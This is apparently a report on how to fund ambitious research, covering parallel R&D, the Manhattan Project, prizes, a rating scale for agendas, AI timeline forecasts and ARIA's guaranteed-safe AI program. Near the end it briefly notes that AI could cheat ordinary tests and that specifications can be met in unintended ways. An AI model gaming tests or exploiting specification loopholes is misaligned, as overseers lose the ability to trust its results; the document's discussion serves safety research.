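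Some problems need equipment that is too expensive for an ordinary grant. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives telescopes, particle accelerators, supercomputers and large databases as examples. This is a reason to build the equipment centrally, but not to decide centrally how everyone uses it. Astronomers have long separated these decisions. One large team builds a telescope to an agreed design, and then small groups from around the world compete for a few nights on it to test their own ideas.

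## Parallel approaches, competition and prizes

In a parallel approach, a funder pays several groups to attempt the same task in different ways, knowing that one success will be enough. The economist Richard Nelson argued in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) and in a 1961 article that this can be cheaper than backing one design.

### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through Nelson's main example, in which the Air Force wants a new fighter:

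1. It orders prototypes of one or more designs. Each costs $10 million, and all of them take 20 months.
2. Test flights show whether a design is good (a 40% chance) or poor (60%).
3. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months. Finishing a poor one takes $100 million and 50 months.
4. The Air Force finishes one good design if it has one, and otherwise a poor one.

With one prototype, the expected cost in millions is 10 + (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 100) = 90. With two, the chance that both are poor is 0.6² = 0.36, so the expected cost is 20 + (0.64 × 50) + (0.36 × 100) = 88. The second prototype more than pays for itself. The last column of the table adds $1 million for each month the Air Force has to wait:

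| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $146.2 million |

Three prototypes are best here. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that RAND's research also concluded that attempts beyond three or four add little.

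Changing the numbers shows what the argument depends on:

- Cheap early work. If a prototype cost $30 million, the second one would add $18 million to the expected cost and save the same seven months.
- Real uncertainty. If 95% of designs were good, the second prototype would add about $7.6 million and save six weeks.
- Informative early tests. If test flights couldn't tell good designs from poor ones, the second prototype would add $10 million and save no time at all.

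Scherer objects that Nelson considered only building all the prototypes at once. The Air Force could instead build one, order a second only if the first was poor, and a third only if the second was poor too. That lowers the expected cost to $80.4 million, less than any of the parallel plans, but raises the expected time to 65.7 months. Parallel work therefore mainly saves time, and building one prototype at a time beats the parallel plans only if a month's delay costs less than about $0.5 million.

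Funding projects in successive batches often works better than funding them all at once or one at a time. In another of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5% chance of success and the funder wants a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. The cheapest of the schedules he considered starts with 6 projects and, as long as every project fails, adds new batches of 7, 8, 10, 12 and finally 17. If an early project succeeds, the funder never pays for the later ones. Waiting is even more valuable if later teams can learn from earlier failures.

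### Attempts that share an assumption

These calculations treat each attempt as independent. Five independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of at least one success.

Now suppose that all five attempts rely on the same assumption, as projects within one AI safety agenda might. The assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and each attempt has a 20% chance of success if it is true and no chance if it is false. Each attempt still has a 10% chance overall, so a reviewer who rated them one by one would see no difference. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^5) ≈ 34%.

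The gap widens as the funder adds projects. Twenty independent attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success, while twenty that share the assumption would give 49%, and adding more could never raise that above 50%. A funder who already has five projects that share the assumption should therefore look for one that doesn't need it. Such a project with a 5% chance of success would help as much as a sixth that shares the assumption and has a 10% chance, since either would bring the overall chance to about 37%. She could also pay someone to test the assumption, which may well cost less than another project.

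Dependence between projects can also raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out that basic research sometimes has only one right approach, and nobody knows in advance which it is. If at most one of five approaches can be right and each has a 10% chance, trying all five gives a 50% chance of success.

Dasgupta and Maskin's main result is that teams competing for a winner-takes-all reward choose projects that are too similar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two teams race for $10 million using the same method, which has a 50% chance of working. If it works, they tie and split the money, so each can expect $2.5 million on average. If one team switches to an independent method with the same odds, the chance that somebody succeeds rises from 50% to 75%. A funder who values success at $10 million gains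 $2.5 million from the switch. The team that switched gains only $1.25 million, because its rival also wins outright more often. If switching costs $2 million, the team won't switch, even though the funder would want it to.

A director who runs the whole effort can avoid this problem by deciding who tries what.

### The Manhattan Project

The first atomic bombs could use either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium and is extremely hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor, and nobody had built one when the Manhattan Project began. In October 1942 Leslie Groves asked his scientists how accurately they could estimate the amount of material a bomb would need. They said to within a factor of ten, so he had to plan for a hundredfold range.

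Earlier that year, officials were considering five ways to produce the material, and Scherer reports that they expected each to cost about $100 million. James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, wanted to keep them all. In a letter that Lenfle quotes, he warned that dropping any of them could mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". In November the officials canceled a plant that would have separated uranium in centrifuges, because the technical problems were too hard. Centrifuges later became the preferred method for poorer countries, so a method dropped during a race may still be a good one.

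Work continued on plutonium reactors and on two ways to separate uranium. Gaseous diffusion forced uranium gas through porous barriers, and electromagnetic separation used magnets to bend beams of uranium. Most of the effort at Robert Oppenheimer's laboratory in Los Alamos went into a "gun" that would fire one piece of material into another. A small group worked on a backup called implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium. An even smaller group studied the hydrogen bomb, which Oppenheimer didn't expect to be ready during the war.

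By the spring of 1944, neither of the project's separation methods was enriching uranium enough. Then the first plutonium from a reactor turned out to split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples. In a gun-type bomb, it would start a chain reaction before the two pieces met, and the bomb would fizzle. The project's only working design therefore needed enriched uranium that it couldn't produce.

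Groves and Oppenheimer responded in three ways:

- They moved people. In July 1944 Oppenheimer took two weeks to reorganize Los Alamos around implosion, on which the backup group had already made important progress. For another month he kept the staff and equipment he would need to restart the plutonium gun, in case the measurements were wrong.
- They added a method. The project had rejected thermal diffusion, which separates uranium using differences in temperature, but the Navy had kept working on it. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant.
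- They combined methods. Thermal diffusion could enrich uranium only slightly, so they fed its output into the gaseous diffusion plant, and that plant's output into the electromagnetic one.

The last step was possible because all three plants produced uranium and differed only in how much they enriched it. Engineers could connect them without redesigning any. They couldn't connect the uranium and plutonium routes this way, so the project pursued both to the end.

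In Nelson's model, the Air Force picks one winner and drops the rest. Lenfle argues that this leaves out much of the value of parallel work, because managers can also start new attempts, combine them and move people between them. That requires someone with authority over all the attempts, as Groves had.

Because the Manhattan Project was urgent, Groves started designing and building factories with very little laboratory data, and by November 1942 the project's leaders had decided to skip pilot plants and go directly to full-scale production. Groves's rule was to build both methods if one was good and another was promising. Scientists had to concentrate on whatever might be useful soonest, although whole areas of plutonium chemistry deserved years of study. Even so, by the spring of 1944 the project had missed all of its original delivery dates. Lenfle thinks that with more time its leaders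 would probably have done the basic research first, and that the bomb would then have taken years longer.

The case doesn't prove that the project needed so many routes. The uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, and the plutonium bomb hit Nagasaki three days later, so either material alone would have produced a weapon. But in the summer of 1944, nobody could be sure that either would work. The project also had nearly unlimited money, which few funders can offer.

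### Who pays for a prize

An inducement prize lets a funder get parallel attempts at a problem without choosing the teams, but the funder still has to define the target. *Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) divides prize design into the technical specification, the reward, the rules on who qualifies, and how the contest is run and judged. The paper applies this framework to the Progressive Automotive X Prize, which offered $10 million for highly efficient cars. The central target was a car that could go 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of gasoline. A target like this leaves engineers free to choose a battery, a small engine or a very light body.

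Challenge Works (2026), which runs prizes, says this freedom lowers barriers to entry and attracts unusual competitors. This claim is convincing for contests that require only a laptop, such as the Netflix contest, but much less so for those that require a rocket.

With a prize, the entrants bear the cost of failure. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) reports that 26 teams spent more than $100 million between them competing for the $10 million X Prize for suborbital spaceflight. If every team had an equal chance of winning, each could expect about $385,000 in prize money, but they spent nearly $4 million on average. Even the winner needed money long before it could collect the prize, and its backer, Paul Allen, put in more than $20 million.

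Entrants therefore need a rich backer, an employer who will pay their salaries, or a product they can sell afterwards. A prize won't help a team that has none of these, even if the team would probably win.

### A century of farm machinery

Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas studied contests that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. The society announced most of its prizes a year in advance and tested the machines in practical trials, often on working farms. Inventors entered 15,032 inventions, and the society gave 1,986 awards. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a machine to bind sheaves of corn because none of the entries worked well enough. The contest stayed open, and the American inventor Cyrus McCormick won it the next year with an improved machine.

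The prizes attracted entries. Doubling the prize money in a category brought in about 7% more entrants, and each extra medal brought in about 12% more. The number of cash prizes mattered more than their size. Doubling the number raised entries by 23%, while raising the average value reduced entries slightly.

On average, the prize money covered only about a third of one machine's sale price. Winners mostly wanted the publicity, since the society's approval was a powerful advertisement. *Prizes, Publicity and Patents* (Moser and Nicholas, 2013) also treats awards without money as a way to encourage innovation.

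It is harder to tell whether the prizes led to more invention, because the society might have offered them in fields that were already advancing quickly. From 1856 to 1872, however, it rotated the prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed three-year cycle, which is unlikely to have matched the timing of inventions. In those years, each extra medal was associated with about 8% more patents in its category, and doubling the prize money with less than 1% more. Brunt and colleagues found no detectable effect on patents over the whole century.

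Brunt and colleagues also found no sign that inventors had switched from other kinds of machine, but they acknowledge that inventors who knew the cycle could have delayed their work until the right year. Some may also have taken out patents only because they feared that rivals at the show would copy their machines. There is therefore good evidence that prizes attract entrants, but only suggestive evidence that they create new inventions.

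Results from another British society are less favorable to prizes. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand prizes from the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, found that people with commercially valuable inventions usually patented them and ignored the prizes. The Royal Society of Arts at first refused to reward patented inventions, while the agricultural society accepted them. A sponsor who makes inventors choose between a patent and a prize will probably get the less valuable inventions. *A theory of grand innovation prizes* (Galasso, Mitchell and Virág, 2018) notes that large modern prizes usually let the winner keep the patent.

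*Inventing Prizes* (Khan, 2015) argues that the most famous historical prizes may be misleading case studies, and that prize systems in Britain, France and the United States had several weaknesses in design and practice. The research group Rethink Priorities found little quantitative evidence on how prizes affect innovation. Big prizes are usually too different from one another to compare.

### The DARPA Grand Challenge

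In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle was fastest over a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles set out and none finished. The one that went farthest, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered a little over seven miles.

DARPA doubled the prize and ran a second race in October 2005, over 132 miles. Five of the 23 vehicles finished, and Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours. All but one of the 23 went further than the best vehicle had the year before.

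This is close to an ideal problem for a prize. Everyone could see whether a vehicle had crossed the finish line, a team could practice in the desert whenever it liked, and a failed run usually showed what to fix. A university laboratory could afford to enter if it found a sponsor, as Stanford did when Volkswagen supplied its car. But the prize doesn't fully explain such rapid progress, because DARPA and other agencies had been giving grants for research on self-driving vehicles since the 1980s, and several of the leading teams drew on that work.

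The races also fell far short of the larger goal. In 2000 Congress had called for a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015, and the military came nowhere near that. A desert course with no traffic and no enemy tested only part of what such a vehicle would have to do.

### Where prizes fail

A prize without an agreed test can end in a long dispute. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. John Harrison, a clockmaker, solved the problem in the 1750s after decades of work. He and the officials then fought over the conditions, including whether one accurate timekeeper was enough or other makers had to be able to copy it. He received no further payment until 1773, and even then not the full amount. An entrant who expects this kind of dispute will value the prize at much less than its stated amount.

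Prizes also work badly for long, expensive projects, because investors have to wait years for a reward that a rival may win. In 2007 Google offered $30 million in prizes for private teams that could land a robot on the Moon, drive it 500 meters and send back pictures. After several extensions the contest ended in 2018 without a winner. One of the finalists, the Israeli group SpaceIL, continued anyway and crashed its lander on the Moon the following year. It had spent about $100 million, most of it from donors rather than investors hoping to profit from the prize.

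Even when somebody wins a prize, the sponsor may not get what it wanted. Netflix paid $1 million in 2009 for a 10% improvement in the accuracy of predicted ratings, but never used the full winning system. It decided that the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work, and by then its customers were moving from DVDs to streaming. Three teams shared the Automotive X Prize in 2010, but none of their cars went into mass production, even though the rules had asked for a business plan.

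A more detailed target can prevent some of these failures, but each added requirement also rules out designs the sponsor hasn't thought of. Galasso and colleagues build on research showing how hard it is to specify every technical feature of a breakthrough in advance. Letting the winner keep the patent may help, since a team that hopes to sell its invention has a reason to care about features the rules don't mention.

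A funder can deal with the shortage of money more directly by paying for early work and still offering a prize at the end. DARPA did this in its next contest, a 2007 race through mock city streets with traffic. It gave 11 teams up to $1 million each to develop their vehicles, let others enter at their own expense, and offered $2 million to the winner.

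## Turning the features into a rating

Two agendas rarely differ in only one of these features. One may have a clear goal but no funding, while another has ten years of funding but no way to tell whether it is working. A funder can compare them by giving each agenda 0, 1 or 2 points on each of six features and adding up the points.

| Feature | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal definition | No document states the finished result | A document states it, but team members describe it differently when asked separately | A document states it, and team members describe it the same way |
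| Maturity of the science | No independent group has reproduced the central effect | Independent groups have reproduced it on a small scale | Every critical component works in realistic conditions |
| Speed of feedback | Results that show what to change take over two years or never come | They take three months to two years | They take less than three months |
| Clarity of the success test | Supporters and skeptics don't accept the same test | They accept a test of one component, or a stand-in for the goal that nobody has checked | They accept a test of the goal itself, or a stand-in that someone has checked on known cases |
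| Funding stability | Written commitments end before the first informative result is due | They last beyond it, but losing one funder or vote would end the work | They last beyond it, and the work would survive losing any one funder or vote |
| Leadership | Nobody with written authority has stopped or redirected a project, and no good researchers from outside the leader's circle have joined | One of these has happened | Both have happened |

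If a program has several parts, the funder scores the weakest essential one. If she can't find evidence for a score, she gives the lower one. For purely mathematical work, the "central effect" is a theorem or method that does what the program needs, at least in a simplified case. The time limits are a judgment call. In five years, a team can make 20 attempts if each takes three months, but only two if each takes two years.

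The evidence is better for some features than for others, and it comes from different kinds of work:

| Feature | Strength of the evidence | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Goal definition | Moderate, mainly from industrial plants | Engineering delivery. In open discovery, a precise goal may help, but fixing the method early can do harm |
| Maturity of the science | Fairly strong for delays and drug approvals, weaker for costs | Mainly engineering delivery. Low scores are normal in open discovery |
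| Speed of feedback | Moderate, from models and historical cases | Both |
| Clarity of the success test | Moderate, from models and the history of vaccines | Both |
| Funding stability | Moderate for elite scientists, weak for large programs | Mainly open discovery, though cancellation can end either kind of program |
| Leadership | Weak, from one agency's records and a few cases | Mainly work between the two regimes |

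Organization gets no points because neither central teams nor separate grants are better in general. The funder can instead note whether the program's organization fits the problem.

### Why the features count equally

Adding up the points gives leadership as much weight as maturity, even though the evidence for leadership is much weaker. Dawes (1979) defended crude formulas like this one in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. He called a formula "proper" if its weights are chosen statistically to best fit past data, and "improper" if they are set any other way, such as by making them all equal.

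Dawes compared both kinds with human judges. In one study, professors at the University of Oregon rated 111 graduate students, and he tried to predict the ratings from each student's test scores, college grades and college. The table shows the correlations between the predictions and the outcome in this study and two others. The last column shows how well the regression predicted outcomes for people whose data hadn't been used to set its weights.

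| Outcome | People per predictor | Judges | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 78 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades at Illinois | 9 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' ratings at Oregon | 37 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The judges came last every time, although the Oregon figure for judges covers only 23 students. Regression did best only in the study with by far the most data. With few cases, regression partly fits coincidences that don't recur in the next group. Dawes puts the minimum at 15 to 20 cases per predictor. Six features would therefore require 90 to 120 finished research programs, all scored on the same scale before anyone knew the results, and nobody seems to have collected such data.

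Equal weights lose little accuracy because moderate changes in the weights barely change the ranking. In Dawes's example with two unrelated traits, a formula that counts the first trait double has a correlation of 0.80 with one that counts the second double. Wainer (1976) proved in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* that equal weights lose almost no accuracy under very general conditions. People can also use equal weights before anyone can measure the outcome, as long as they know whether more or less of each trait is better.

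Dawes thought experts were good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they found. In a study he describes, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. The doctors' overall severity ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the separate details they had recorded did. A funder should therefore score each feature before forming an overall impression of an agenda.

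### When equal weights mislead

Weighting the features equally assumes that a higher score on one always helps, whatever the other scores are. This isn't true of choosing the method in detail, which helps when building a chemical plant but can harm open discovery, so the scale measures only whether the result is clear. The assumption also fails for fast feedback if the test is misleading, so the scale counts only results that show the team what to change.

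Adding up points can also hide a fatal weakness. An agenda with full marks on five features would score 10 out of 12 even if nobody could reproduce its central effect. Almudi and her co-authors built a formula that multiplies the ratings, so this agenda would score zero, but so would Volta's battery. A reasonable compromise is to add up the points and list every zero next to the total.

The weights matter more when features trade off. Quick tests are often less valid, so one agenda might get 2 points for feedback and 0 for its success test, while another gets the reverse. If their other scores match, they tie under equal weights, and giving either feature more weight breaks the tie. The funder can check from the size of a lead whether it depends on the weights. Two agendas can differ by at most two points on any feature, so a lead of three or more remains if she doubles the weight of any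 one feature or drops that feature. A lead of one or two points may disappear, so she should treat it as a tie.

Statisticians also disagree about how often equal weights work. In *Simpler Isn't Better*, Michael Nelson disputes later results by Dana and Dawes and recommends regression except in the very rare case where strong prior knowledge exists about how the variables are related. His argument would be a good reason to switch to regression if someone scored a hundred finished programs. Until then the funder has no data for a regression, but shouldn't expect much precision from equal weights. Even the Oregon formula, with its correlation of 0.48, explained only about 23% of the variation in the professors' ratings.

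### Counting the same fact twice

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of ambitious programs deliver. The odds are then 1 to 9. An agenda has a clear goal, a clear test and fast feedback, and each of these doubles the odds. If they are independent, the odds become 8 to 9:

8 ÷ (8 + 9) ≈ 47%

But all three might reflect a single fact, such as that the team has chosen a target it can easily measure. The odds then double only once, to 2 to 9:

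2 ÷ (2 + 9) ≈ 18%

If the features overlap only partly, the probability falls in between. A funder who assumes independence could therefore believe that an agenda has about a 50% chance of delivering when its real chance is below 20%.

Dawes describes a real example, though he doesn't present it as a problem. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate bullets on stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted all three equally. The two risk ratings were almost identical because both depended on how deeply a bullet penetrated, so penetration got about two-thirds of the weight. This did little harm here, since the city found a bullet that stopped people more reliably than the old one and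 was less likely to injure them.

One safeguard is to let each piece of evidence support only one score. If the funder gives an agenda 2 points for its goal because it has a published target, she needs separate evidence, such as a trial of the measurement on known cases, to give it 2 points for its test. This reduces double counting but can't remove it, because a good team tends to do several things well.

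To turn a total into a probability, a funder would need to know how often similar programs deliver, how much each feature changes the odds, and how much the features overlap. Nobody knows any of these for ambitious research programs. A total of 8 doesn't mean an agenda is twice as likely to deliver as one with a total of 4, or that it has a two-thirds chance of delivering. The ratings can rank agendas roughly and show where each is weakest. The weaknesses are often more useful than the ranking to a funder who can still change the plan.

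### The next milestone and the full goal

Each agenda needs one rating for its nearest concrete milestone, meaning the next result that someone outside the team could check, and another for its full safety goal. The two ratings can differ widely. At the time of the 2005 DARPA race, finishing the desert course would have scored well, but Congress's goal of crewless combat vehicles would have scored much lower on the maturity of the science and other features.

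Averaging the milestone and goal ratings would misrepresent both. If an agenda scores 10 for its milestone and 3 for its goal, the milestone may be a good investment, but reaching it would be little evidence that the goal is achievable. The funder should also score money and leadership separately for the milestone and the goal. A three-year grant, for example, may easily cover the milestone but run out long before the first informative result on the full goal.

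### Will it arrive in time?

A safety method that arrives after the AI it was designed for may be too late to help, even if its agenda scored well. The rating gives no points for arriving in time, because that depends mostly on AI companies and forecasts of it can change within months while the agenda stays the same.

Forecasts from 2026 differ by more than two decades. They also define advanced AI in different ways:

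- The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the earliest dates. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.
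- Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was two to three years away. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). In December 2025 he had still thought it could take five to ten years, Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports.
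- Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave September 2032 for the first general AI system in a March copy that Longterm Wiki kept. Among other things, the system must pass a two-hour conversation test against judges who try to catch it out, according to a copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*.
- The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, said 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group thought 80% likely. AGI here has to beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labor.

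Under a looser definition, some people think AGI is already here. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% of 103 AI researchers said so in an October survey by the news site Cybernews. The survey asked about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

Definitions can't explain the whole spread. The Forecasting Research Institute and the AI Futures Project both asked about AI that outperforms people at nearly all white-collar work, but their dates are about twenty years apart. New evidence may explain some of the gap. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that in November METR, an independent research organization, estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's AI models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025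 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also estimated that most of the speed-up was due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues call this the biggest reason for their new forecast. Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project had reported that its timelines were only slightly shorter than before.

Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. But forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and concluded that superforecasters had underestimated it most, experts had underestimated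 it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. That record is short, but it's a reason to take the early dates seriously.

A funder can consider several forecasts instead of picking one. She can ask whether an agenda would probably deliver by the end of 2028, by 2032 or by 2050, and see how much its value depends on the deadline. As an invented example, suppose an agenda needs eight years of work and then has a 40% chance of delivering. If there is a 30% chance that advanced AI takes longer than eight years, the agenda has about a 12% chance of delivering in time.

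That calculation treats the two as independent, which they probably aren't. AI that speeds up AI research could also speed up safety research, though not all of it equally. Inc. Russia's report on recent AI-assisted work in mathematics and physics points out that AI can't shorten the real-world experiments that physics, chemistry and biology often need. A theoretical agenda may therefore gain more from faster AI than one that depends on laboratory work.

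## Guaranteed-safe AI rated

A hypothetical example shows how the world model, safety specification and verifier of guaranteed-safe AI could work together, and what the guarantee would not cover.

### A guarantee for a power grid

A network operator wants an AI controller to decide, every five minutes, how much power a region's batteries should store or release. Under the framework that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, the operator needs three things before switching it on:

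1. A world model. Equations describe how the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz, responds to supply and demand. Probabilities describe how often power stations fail. Demand can take any value within a range, since nobody can predict exactly when people will boil their kettles.
2. A safety specification. On any given day, the chance that the frequency falls below 49.5 hertz must be at most 1 in 100,000.
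3. A verifier. A program checks a proof that the controller stays within this limit in the model.

Nobody could confirm such a small probability by watching the grid, because that would take centuries. One kind of proof, a supermartingale certificate, instead gives every possible state of the grid a danger score. The score is never negative, and it has to meet three conditions:

- In every state where the frequency is too low, the score is at least 1.
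- At the start of the day, the score is at most 0.00001.
- From any state, and for any demand in the range, the score doesn't rise on average after the controller's next action.

A gambler with £1 in a game that never favors him has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever reaching £100,000. For the same reason, a score that starts at 0.00001 has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever reaching 1. An AI can do the hard work of finding a suitable score. The checker only has to confirm that the score meets the conditions, so the operator doesn't have to trust the AI.

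Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts from weak to strong:

| Part | Weakest version | Strongest version | Version in the grid example |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, with the assumptions hidden in the AI's training data | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | Equations and probabilities that experts have audited |
| Safety specification | None | Everything people might want, in every situation | One hand-written limit |
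| Verifier | No numerical guarantee | A proof short enough for people to read | A proof that a program can check |

The proof is about the model, and the model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to allow for this. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, it stays right for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. A day has 288 five-minute steps. If ε is 1 in 100,000, the chance that the model goes wrong on a given day could be as high as:

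1 − 0.99999^288 ≈ 0.29%

That is nearly 300 times the risk in the specification, so the operator would gain almost nothing from a tighter proof and a lot from a better model. The probability that the model stays right for a whole year could be as low as 35%.

The specification can be wrong too. A controller could meet a requirement to keep the frequency steady by cutting off a town. The operator could add a limit on disconnections, but would still have to think of everything else that might go wrong.

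Some of these errors are manageable. A monitor can compare incoming data with the model and switch to a simple backup controller when the two disagree. The operator can also approve the controller for one day at a time, which keeps n small. Neither measure helps much if the blackout is the first sign of a modelling error.

### The history of Safeguarded AI

Electricity grids were also one of ARIA's own examples. Balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022–23, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), so even small improvements could save a lot. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported that ARIA unveiled the program in April 2024 and planned to finish with a proof of concept in one domain.

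The 2024 thesis for what is now Ammann's program promised three demonstrations. The first was a shared platform for writing models and checking proofs. The second would show that advanced AI could help experts build the models and train controllers that a verifier could check. The third was a controller doing valuable work in a real, safety-critical setting. Dalrymple, the program's first director, hoped to change how rival AI developers saw their options. He reasoned that they could rationally agree to a safe route if it took less than 15 years and earned more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way.

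ARIA dropped the second demonstration first. In June 2025, it advertised an £18 million grant for a single organization to run all the machine-learning work until the end of 2027 (ARIA, *Phase 2*, 2025). It cancelled the competition that November, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he had come to think he would probably select nobody, because ordinary AI models would soon have most of the abilities the grant was meant to develop. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately.

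In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned second round of physical demonstrations, in areas such as grids and supply chains, in favor of cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann aims for "credible proof points" by late 2027, with the most important applications coming later from other people.

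A £20 million call for cybersecurity teams opened the same month. ARIA planned to choose the first teams by the end of July and start work in September. In mid-November, according to the page for Ammann's program, ARIA still planned to announce the winners "in the coming months". By then it had reopened the call on a rolling basis, with the next decisions due on November 30.

Cancelling the £18 million grant looks like good active management and a proper use of the director's power to stop projects. The director changed his mind when the evidence changed, his managers agreed quickly, and the money went to tools that better AI models would make more useful.

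Dropping the physical demonstrations is harder to judge. ARIA explains on the page for Ammann's program that fast progress in AI had disproved one of the program's founding hypotheses, that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. This is a serious problem for the gatekeeper plan, because a gatekeeper protects people only from AI that runs behind it. If anyone can get powerful AI without one, it makes sense to strengthen the systems it might attack. But a grid controller with a real guarantee would still have been valuable, and faster AI progress should have made it easier to build.

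The change is therefore a retreat from the full goal, even if ARIA will probably get more for its money. But it is weak evidence that the full goal is impossible, because ARIA stopped before any team had tried to run a guaranteed controller on a real grid, and did so for reasons related to politics and the pace of AI. The existing physical projects could still finish their first phase. One team, for example, had interviewed more than 80 people in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

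### AI-written proofs of software

The agenda's nearest milestone is a verified security component, which builds on software that people have already proved correct. Ammann's call for proposals cites DARPA's HACMS program, whose verified control software withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and seL4, the verified core of an operating system. Proving seL4's 9,300 lines of code correct took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a program of 100,000 lines would take about 290 person-years, and the effort has tended to grow faster than the code.

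AI could make this much less work. The call cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, off-the-shelf AI models had to write a program and a proof that it met the specification. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for the Rust language) and 27% in Lean. Part of the gap is probably because Dafny fills in many proof steps automatically, while Lean usually requires more of them to be spelled out. AI models have improved a lot since 2025. In 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which would have taken people 2 to 17 weeks, according to Ammann's thesis. That project involved no proofs, but it suggests that AI can now handle much larger programs.

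This progress raises the milestone's score for the maturity of the science from 0 to 1. People had already shown that verified software can resist attack, but the plan also requires AI to write most of the proofs, and AI can now do this on a small scale. The score would rise to 2 if components with AI-written proofs held up in realistic conditions. The full goal's maturity score stays at 0 because the benchmark supplied the specifications and didn't require a model of the physical world.

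Proof checkers also give fast, exact feedback. They can often reject a faulty proof within minutes and show which step failed. They are much harder for an AI to cheat than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But a checker doesn't test whether the specification itself is right. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and the checker will accept a proof that it does.

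ARIA therefore plans to have an independent team attack each component. The work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify, one week of attacks, and one week to review the results and pick the next target. A team that starts in January 2027 could complete five cycles before the program ends. The slowest part of each cycle takes less than three months, so the milestone scores 2 for feedback.

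The attacks are a weaker test of success than they appear, because real attackers have longer than a week and a clean report could mean either that the component is secure or that the attackers missed something. ARIA could estimate how often attackers miss flaws by secretly planting known ones in some components and counting how many are found. The test scores 1 because, until someone does that, it is an unchecked proxy for real security.

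Even a perfect component would protect against only some attacks. The call excludes phishing, badly configured systems and tampering with suppliers, and estimates that the remaining kinds of attack account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. A proof about a program's source code also doesn't rule out errors in the compiler, which translates the code for the machine, or weaknesses in the chip.

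### Can a model cover the physical world?

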